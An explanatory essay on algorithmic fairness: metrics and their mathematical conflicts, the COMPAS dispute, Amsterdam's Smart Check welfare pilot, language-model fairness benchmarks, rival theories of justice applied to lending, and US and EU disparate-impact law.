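Statistical parity protects a group from carrying more than its share of a burden or getting less than its share of a benefit. People who distrust official records have reason to ask for it, because they can check it without knowing who actually has the outcome being predicted. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to jobs and university places but hard to justify for predicting crime. It also ignores whom the tool picks within each group. An employer with equal numbers of male and female applicants could satisfy it by interviewing the ten strongest men and ten women chosen at random. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) gives several examples of systems that satisfy statistical parity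 but are still blatantly unfair to individuals.

Equal error rates concern two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Both should be the same in each group:

*P(F = 1 | Y = 0, a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, b)*

*P(F = 0 | Y = 1, a) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, b)*

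A defendant who will not reoffend would want false positive rates to be equal across groups, so that their group does not make the tool more likely to label them dangerous. When being flagged brings a benefit, such as medical treatment, patients who need it care more about equal false negative rates.

Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be equally reliable in both groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome:

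*P(Y = 1 | F = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, b)*

Calibration extends this to tools that give a score S instead of a yes or no. It requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) for every score s. A judge who acts on the scores would want calibration. Without it, the judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

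Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues require a system to treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task:

*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*

Here d(x, y) is how much people x and y differ for the purpose at hand, M(x) is the system's treatment of x (its probability of making each possible decision), and D is the difference between two treatments. A rejected applicant whose file is nearly identical to a successful applicant's would appeal to this principle. However, someone has to choose d, and people often disagree about that choice. Two women with different mammography risk scores are similar under one reasonable choice of d and very different under another.

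Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group:

*P(F₍a₎ = 1 | X = x, a) = P(F₍b₎ = 1 | X = x, a)*

X is the information recorded about the person, F₍a₎ is the decision given the person's actual group, a, and F₍b₎ is the decision the tool would have made if the same person had belonged to group b. Finding F₍b₎ takes more than changing the recorded group, because a person of another ethnicity might also have gone to a different school and lived on a different street. This measure appeals to people who believe that discrimination has already shaped the information recorded about them. It requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021)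 points out that someone must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare with the real one.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

The measures for groups are tied together by simple arithmetic. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p, meaning that a share p of them actually have the outcome. The tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a tool with a PPV of 80% makes one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N members without the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

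*FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)*

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the base rate is the only term on the right-hand side that can differ. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 with base rates of 50% and 20%, where both have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%.

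| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly left alone | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Someone in group A without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B without it. This can happen even if the tool has no data on group membership.

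Closing this gap would create another. If FPR and FNR were both 20% in each group, the tool would flag 160 members of group B wrongly and 160 correctly. Flags would then be right 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B. If instead PPV were 80% and FPR were 5% in both groups, the tool would miss 400 of the 500 people with the outcome in group A, compared with 40 of 200 in group B. Equalizing selection rates by flagging half of group B, as the tool does in group A, would produce at least 300 wrong flags, because only 200 members of group B have the outcome.

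### Two theorems and the COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova used this formula to prove that when base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive value cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. (A tool that never flags anyone wrongly escapes, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups.)

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. They considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, people with the outcome should have the same average score in one group as in the other, and the same should hold for people without the outcome. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the available information is enough to predict the outcome with certainty. Even with equal base rates, a tool that meets all three conditions can still be useless, because giving everybody the same score is one way to meet them. The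 theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of human experts estimating probabilities would face the same limits as software.

Both papers responded to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the tool using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, black people were about half as likely as white people to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both races, and other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated.

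Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova gives the recorded reoffending rates as 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if PPV and FNR are the same for both groups. But the recorded rates are based on arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than the recorded one, and scores that look well calibrated against arrests may overstate the risk that black defendants will reoffend.

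Some philosophers deny that the theorems reveal a conflict within fairness. In 2021 Brian Hedden imagined people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. He argued that a tool that predicts heads or tails from the labels treats everyone fairly. Yet if the people are split between two rooms with different mixtures of coins, the tool violates every group measure except calibration. This is a strong reason not to treat every gap in error rates as proof of unfairness. It is a weaker defence of COMPAS, because a criminal record is much less reliable than the labels on Hedden's coins.

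### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried unusually hard to build a fair tool of this kind and, more unusually, let outsiders examine the result. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of cases. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors. It had reason to be careful, because the national government was found that year to have wrongly accused thousands of parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud.

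The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the data, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the people involved saw the system. Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, although other characteristics could correlate with them.

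Lighthouse's figures for the first version show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

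The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, so the city could not have closed every gap without a near-perfect model. These base rates come from caseworkers' and investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

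The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that the reliability of flags had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups. Their measure differs from the false positive rate because it divides by everyone in the group. In the worked example, wrongly flagging 100 people in each group would equalise it at 10%, yet people without the outcome would run a 20% risk in group A and a 12.5% risk in group B. An applicant who had done nothing wrong could reasonably prefer the other measure. (Satisfying either one does not make a system lawful, and TUe's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, examines how far group measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.)

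Before anyone tested the model for bias on new applications, the city presented it to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives who advised on welfare policy. After three meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It said that using age was discriminatory, that democratic control was lacking, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment. No fairness measure could have answered the proportionality objection, because a tool can spread needless investigations evenly across groups and still cause too many of them.

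In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

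The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The model therefore learned a weaker link between needing investigation and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap in the city's chosen measure, but it considerably widened the gap in the reliability of flags, and parents fared worse compared with people without children. The theorems rule out closing all the gaps at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several of them, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

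The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the corrected model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. One employee checked each application the model flagged, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

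The bias reversed in live use. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse, the model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Part of the reason was probably that the cut-off for a flag was too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That does not explain why the bias changed direction, but chance may have contributed, because 1,600 applications divide into small groups. Five yes-or-no characteristics, such as being a woman or a parent, create 32 combinations, with an average of 50 applications each. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave migrant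 women, for example, worse off without anyone noticing.

The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model. It reports that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts may differ because, according to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council later endorsed the decision. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that turned out to contain enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent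 about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, soon after the project ended. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check.

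### Possible ways out

Settling for approximate equality helps only to a limited extent. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. With base rates of 22% and 20%, and the PPV and FNR of the worked example, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, a gap few people would object to. With base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, the false positive rates would still be 14% and 9% even if PPV were allowed to differ by 15 points (85% in group A and 70% in group B).

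Another option is to drop the measures that matter least in a given situation. Chowdhury and Klautzer (2025), in *Shaping an adaptive approach to address the ambiguity of fairness in AI*, recommend choosing by context and involving the people concerned, because no single definition suits every use. This rules out some measures, such as requiring a cancer test to flag the same share of two groups when one has far more cancer. It will not settle every case, since ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure to apply to the same tool in the same courts.

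Better data can shrink the conflict by making predictions more accurate. If PPV rose to 99% and FNR fell to 1% in the worked example, the false positive rates would be 1% and 0.25%. Better data can also correct a base rate that biased policing or caseworkers have distorted, but it will not remove a real difference between groups. Starke, Blanke and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on the (Un)fairness of Artificial Intelligence*, also warn that gathering more data on minorities can expose people who already face a lot of scrutiny to even more.

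Testing for bias usually requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) shows how to search for bias without such data. It examines a tool that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to help decide which students to check. The tool contributed to indirect discrimination even though it followed simple rules, so avoiding machine learning does not guarantee fairness.

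Changing what happens to the people an algorithm flags may achieve more than changing the algorithm. Chouldechova notes that some American risk scores are used to direct help to people who might reoffend, and a wrong flag then harms the person far less than a longer sentence would. The false positive rates remain unequal, but the inequality matters less. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied. The worst mistake would then be to miss someone who is entitled (a false negative). A city that still wanted to catch faulty claims could begin with a phone call about a missing document and keep home visits for cases with stronger evidence.

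The remaining option is not to use such a system. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality". Refusing to profile people protects them from a new source of error, but somebody still has to choose whom to investigate. Starke and colleagues cite the argument that bias in software is easier to fix than bias in people. Amsterdam's experience only partly supports this, because the project revealed the caseworkers' bias but the developers' correction of the model did not last.

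Choosing whom to investigate by lottery would avoid both human and machine bias. Investigating a random quarter of each group would give equal selection rates, a false positive rate of 25% in both groups and a false negative rate of 75% in both. Only predictive value would differ, at 50% in group A and 20% in group B, because it would equal each group's base rate. Until 2007, Amsterdam went further and visited every applicant at home. That treated everyone alike, but it meant searching the homes of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. It is therefore easy to treat groups equally if it doesn't matter how many people are investigated needlessly or how many faulty claims go through.

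### When a language model should treat groups differently

A chatbot answers many kinds of questions, often with no later outcome that could be used to count its errors. Developers therefore tend to test for bias by changing a word in a question, such as "man" to "woman", and checking whether the answer changes. This resembles a crude version of counterfactual fairness, and it assumes that the answer should stay the same, which is sometimes wrong. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude claimed that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

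*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. It introduced eight new benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question asks which headgear a clothing shop may refuse to allow under its rule that employees wear nothing on their heads. The shop may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion.

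They scored models on two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions the model answers correctly among those that call for a distinction between groups. Contextual awareness measures whether a model distinguishes only when it should. To calculate it, they divided the number of those same correct answers by that number plus the number of times the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. Guessing gives a score of one third on either measure.

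Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on older fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Telling models to pay more attention to differences improved it, but they then also distinguished between groups when they should not have.

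These models are two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, and performance on multiple-choice questions may not predict how a model writes a reference letter. The criticism of the older benchmarks does not depend on these scores, because a model can get a perfect score on a test that rewards identical answers and still give Muslim employees wrong advice about their rights.

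Four of the eight new benchmarks test facts, such as who is overrepresented in an occupation. The other four contain value judgments, such as that employers should try harder to recruit from underrepresented groups. Someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree with some of the answers scored as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and values and generally not to average the results into a single fairness score.

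## Rival ideas of justice and what each asks of an AI system

Choosing between fairness measures requires some view of what people owe one another. Theories of justice offer different views, which would lead engineers to build different systems. Suppose a bank has money for one more $50,000 small-business loan, and its model must rank four applicants.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Owner's yearly income | Average yearly gain from the loan | Background |
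|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 97% | $90,000 | $20,000 | Wealthy parents financed the business |
| Grocer | 88% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Grew up where no bank had a branch, so has a short credit history |
| Café owner | 88% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Gambled away an inheritance |
| Carpenter | 95% | $45,000 | $9,000 | Has paid every bill for 20 years |

A bank that cared only about repayment would choose the software firm.

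### The greatest total benefit

A utilitarian designer would train the model to predict how much a loan adds to total well-being, without treating money as a direct measure of it. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the grocer's $10,000 is worth about twice as much as the software owner's $20,000, because her income rises by 50% and the software owner's by 22%. The grocer and the café owner therefore tie for first place. The bank should expect to lose up to $4,500 more on either of them than on the software firm, but only once, and it could spread the loss over many better-off people.

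Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Suppose checking recent immigrants' loan applications costs a bank so much that it would do more good by lending to other people. On a utilitarian view, the bank's AI model should then reject every recent immigrant without reviewing the application. Utilitarians reply that such a policy would breed resentment and discourage enterprise, so it would rarely do the most good once all its effects were counted. They are probably right, but the immigrants' claim to be considered would still depend on those side effects, and Rawls objected to that kind of dependence.

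### The prospects of the worst off

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it. Rawls meant the principle for society's main institutions, such as property law and taxation, so a bank that used it as a reason to lend to its poorest applicant would be misapplying it.

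A designer advising a government on rules for all lenders could properly apply Rawls's difference principle by simulating each rule and comparing the prospects of the worst-off group. Suppose that lending strictly by likelihood of repayment gives an average income of $50,000, with $18,000 for the poorest tenth, and that reserving some loans for first-time borrowers gives $47,000 and $19,000. Rawls would reserve the loans. He would choose lending strictly by likelihood of repayment if jobs and taxes from software firms raised the incomes of the poorest by more than the reserved loans would.

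The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that the principle gives the worst off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much others lose. In the example, it would require reserving the loans even if that raised the poorest tenth's income by only one dollar. Rawls answered that societies choosing between whole institutions rarely face such trade-offs, because the prospects of different groups tend to rise and fall together. This is a factual claim, and the designer's simulations might show that it is false for lending.

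### Bad luck and bad choices

The grocer and the café owner have the same income and the same score, but luck egalitarians would treat them differently. They hold that an inequality is unjust if it comes from circumstances people did not choose, but may be just if it comes from their choices. In 1998 the economist John Roemer suggested applying this by sorting people into types by circumstances beyond their control, then comparing each person's effort with that of others of the same type. A three-year credit history might rank in the bottom quarter among all applicants but in the top tenth among people who grew up without a bank nearby. The model would use the second ranking for the grocer, while the café owner's gambling would still count against him.

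In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson called this approach harsh to people who choose badly and insulting to those it helps, since officials must first judge them inferior. Many luck egalitarians respond that everyone should be guaranteed a decent minimum and held responsible for their choices only above it. The bank would find it harder to avoid prying into applicants' childhoods. It could use district averages instead, but a banker's son who grew up in a poor district would then get the same allowance as his poorer neighbours.

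### Entitlement and desert

Nozick thought people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, regardless of who ends up with what. The bank's owners may therefore lend to whomever they like. The designer should serve their aims without fraud, which means the software firm gets the loan if the owners want profit.

Critics point out that few fortunes are free of past injustice. Nozick accepted this and included a principle for rectifying it. He suggested that, when the details are unknown, a rule much like Rawls's might serve as a rough guide. His theory could therefore justify extensive redistribution in a country whose wealth owes much to slavery or stolen land.

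Desert is a separate idea, though people often confuse the two. Its supporters think people should get what their conduct merits, which favours the carpenter. Their model would use only what the applicant has done, not predictions based on the neighbours. Rawls objected that even the character needed to work hard depends on upbringing, which nobody deserves. Nozick replied that the basis of desert need not itself be deserved. A runner, for example, can deserve a medal even if she did nothing to deserve her lungs. A practical problem is that the carpenter's record partly reflects his ability to afford his bills, not only his conduct.

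### Standing as equals

Anderson thinks the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals. Her view, called relational equality, focuses on how the bank treats its applicants. The designer would give each rejected applicant reasons they can act on and access to a person who can reverse the decision, and would not let the system show staff labels that mark a customer as inferior. A regulator would also worry if every bank bought the same model, because anyone it misjudged would have no other bank to turn to. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are dominated when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is used kindly. The grocer could get her loan and still be dominated if the bank may demand repayment whenever it likes.

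Relational equality does not determine which of the four applicants should get the loan, and an applicant who is refused courteously still goes without it. Anderson replies that people cannot stand as equals without adequate means, so society must guarantee everyone what they need to take part as workers and citizens. Above that level, she accepts inequalities that do not turn into power over others. Her theory rules out many ways of lending but leaves a good deal of choice among the rest.

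### What the loan makes possible

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", that justice should concern what people can actually do and be, which he calls their capabilities. The same resources give different people different amounts of freedom. If the grocer uses a wheelchair and must spend $15,000 adapting her shop, a $50,000 loan leaves her only $35,000 for stock. A designer who followed Sen would let the size and terms of loans vary with such needs, and judge the model by what borrowers can do afterwards as well as by how many it approves.

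Critics complain that Sen never says which capabilities matter most. Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach with him, proposed a list of ten, but Sen prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. He thinks people can often agree that one option is worse than another even if they can't rank every option. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines three children who claim the same flute. One can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Sen thinks each has a serious claim and that there may be no uniquely just answer.

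### Shares, procedures and repair

All these theories concern distributive justice, which is about who should get which benefits and burdens. Procedural justice is about how people make decisions, and corrective justice is about how they repair wrongs. A bank can do well on one kind of justice and badly on another.

The bank could publish its criteria, apply them to everyone and hear appeals in order to be procedurally just. Rawls distinguished between two kinds of procedure. Some, such as criminal trials, aim at an answer that is right independently of the procedure. Others, such as lotteries, make the result fair as long as everyone follows them. If the grocer and the café owner have equally good claims, the bank can fairly draw lots between them. Using a model that breaks ties by postcode would be unfair, even if it did so consistently.

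Corrective justice requires whoever wrongs someone to repair the harm to that person. If a software fault caused the bank to reject the grocer last year, the bank should reconsider her application and perhaps compensate her for lost trade, because fixing the model helps only future applicants.

Historical discrimination is harder to repair, because many victims and wrongdoers are dead. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders run special purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and some lenders have selected borrowers by race or sex. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule restricting these programmes, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect in July. For-profit lenders may no longer select by race, colour, national origin or sex, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections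 in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule. The requirements for non-profit programmes did not change. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that encouraged lenders to set up such programmes (NCUA (2026)).

Supporters say the programmes counteract past and present discrimination. Opponents object that the programmes exclude people who did nothing wrong and help people who may never have been wronged. Strict corrective justice supports the opponents when a lender with no history of discrimination selects borrowers by race. It supports them less when the lender itself refused to serve a district for decades, because helping the present residents may be the closest it can come to compensating the people it wronged.

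### Confucian ideas of role and harmony

Confucian thinkers usually begin with relationships and the duties of each person's role. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that good government requires rulers to act as rulers and fathers as fathers. A Confucian designer might ask what a good lender owes a small borrower, such as advice and patience in a bad year, and what the borrower owes in return. The model could propose terms that would help the relationship last, instead of only accepting or refusing the application.

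Critics fear that talk of harmony and roles protects hierarchy and silences complaint. The classical texts partly answer this. The *Zuo Tradition*, an early chronicle, compares harmony to a soup, which needs different ingredients, and says a minister should point out what is wrong with a plan the ruler favours. Confucians also disagree with one another. Mencius held that rulers must secure people's livelihoods before expecting virtue from them, which would help the grocer and the café owner. Xunzi gave more weight to rank based on merit, which might favour the carpenter.

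Modern Chinese discussion of AI draws on these ideas but does not simply apply them. Digital Watch's *WS #205 Contextualising Fairness* (2024) records a talk by Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University on a two-year study of how societies talk about digital ethics. Chin found that most countries accept similar principles but explain them through different stories. Chinese stories emphasised harmony, roles and decisions by capable people, while Silicon Valley's emphasised equal procedures and individual choice. The Chinese stories had shifted within a few years from treating technology purely as an opportunity to recognising its risks. Chin also said that price discrimination was a major practical concern in China, such as a website charging one customer 800 for a ticket and another 1,000. A loan model that raised interest rates for owners of expensive phones would meet the same objection.

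### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical idea, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets it as a duty to honour relationships in which people share a way of life and care for one another. A lender who followed this view might consider an applicant's record in a savings club, and arrange mediation with a borrower struggling to repay before taking her shop.

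This could hurt an applicant whom the neighbours dislike. African philosophers disagree about how far the community should prevail over the individual. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that individuals become full persons only gradually, by taking part in a community. Kwame Gyekye replied that individuals also have rights that do not depend on the community's approval. On his view, the unpopular applicant should be able to qualify on her own record. Others doubt that ubuntu suits modern life. In 2013 Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that its promoters romanticise small, close communities that no longer exist.

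### Arabic words for injustice

Ibrahim's *The origins, implications, and translations of justice in Arabic* starts from the opposites of *adalah* (justice), which are *thulm* (injustice) and *jawr* (oppression). On this account, justice requires the absence of both, so a designer has to ask who holds power over the system as well as how it treats applicants. *Thulm* can also mean putting a thing in the wrong place, in the wrong amount or at the wrong time. A loan too big for the grocer to repay, or one that arrives after her shop has closed, would be unjust in this sense even if the bank approved every group at the same rate. A verb related to *adalah* can mean to put something right or to abandon an action after reflection. Ibrahim takes the second meaning as a reason to ask whether to build an algorithm at all.

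Muslim thinkers have long disagreed about justice, and the history of a word does not show what its speakers believe. Mu'tazilite theologians held that human reason can recognise justice, while Ash'arites held that it depends on God's command. In lending, the most practical dispute is over interest. Many jurists forbid it in any form, so a system acceptable to them might have to offer the grocer a partnership that shares profit and loss. Others, including Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, a former head of al-Azhar in Cairo, have allowed fixed returns on some bank investments.

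### Justice before fairness in Africa

Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* argues that African AI policy should start from justice, because technical fairness leaves out who owns the infrastructure, controls the data and captures the value. Suppose a foreign company supplies a loan model, keeps the applicants' data and takes most of the profit. The model could treat every applicant equally and still make the country more dependent. The essay cites a United Nations finding that 118 countries remain outside the major initiatives on AI governance, and calls for African institutions to take part from the beginning. It also argues that governments should ask whether a system should exist in its proposed form before asking whether it is transparent and accountable.

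Local ownership does not guarantee justice, since a domestic bank can exploit poor customers too. The grocer also needs an accurate decision, whoever owns the model. These points justify testing for accuracy and bias in addition to asking the wider questions, as *Beyond fairness* accepts, but they do not justify postponing those questions.

### Unequal treatment or unequal effect

Laws against discrimination have to settle part of this dispute. American lawyers distinguish between disparate treatment, where people are treated worse because of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma or test scores for better jobs without showing that either predicted job performance, and these requirements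 excluded many black workers.

Suppose the loan model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of black ones, mainly because it rewards a long credit history. Under the CFPB's old "effects test", which dated from 1977, the lender could defend the model by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but could still lose if, for example, rent records predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Under the new rule, the model is lawful unless someone designed or applied its criteria as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. As NCLC notes, the Act covers business loans as well as consumer credit.

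In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued by the consumer-protection agency in August 2026, gives arguments for doing so. The FTC argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so officials can choose whom to pursue. It also argues that firms that fear a lawsuit may adjust their decisions to balance racial outcomes, which would mean the government was pushing them into the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Another objection is that investigators often have to guess people's race from their surnames and addresses. The FTC also considers it wrong to call firms racist without evidence of motive, and says courts can already see through false excuses for intentional discrimination.

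Defenders of the old test reply that intentions are easy to hide and that harm can occur without intent. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites a finding that applicants of colour were refused mortgages more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score and income. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), has warned of biases built into AI hiring tools.

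AI strengthens the defenders' case, because a model can use a proxy for race without anyone intending it. The objection about racial balancing is weaker against the old credit test than against a simple quota, because the test let lenders justify a gap. But a lender who looks for an alternative with a smaller racial gap still takes race into account when choosing a model. Opponents think this is itself unequal treatment, while defenders think it is acceptable because the chosen model applies the same criteria to everyone.

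Disparate impact remains in law despite the federal retreat. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law, which also covers mortgages. Several states apply it to credit under their own laws. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), reads the employment law as covering only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

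Courts may reject these readings. Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule, the second filed on 29 October. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the Court agreed on 19 October to hear a dispute over selective middle schools in Maryland. Parents say a race-neutral admissions policy was meant to disadvantage Asian American children, who were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. In this case the challengers are the ones who want to rely on intention, and the schools can point to the absence of an unequal effect.

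By contrast, a European Union directive adopted in 2000 prohibits neutral rules that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In a case decided in 2015, an electricity company had placed meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town to prevent tampering, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. The EU's Court of Justice held that the directive protected her too and indicated that the practice seemed excessive, but left the final decision to a Bulgarian court. A loan model that gave lower scores to everyone in such a district could face the same challenge.

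The words "necessary" and "appropriate" give judges a lot of discretion, so European lenders may not know in advance whether a model is lawful. The AI Act does not resolve this by defining fairness. Bygrave (2025), in *Fairness as crowd-pleaser*, points out that the Act's operative provisions avoid the word and refer instead to concepts such as fundamental rights. He thinks fairness wins wide support partly because it is vague enough to hide disagreements, and that this vagueness also means it gives little guidance.

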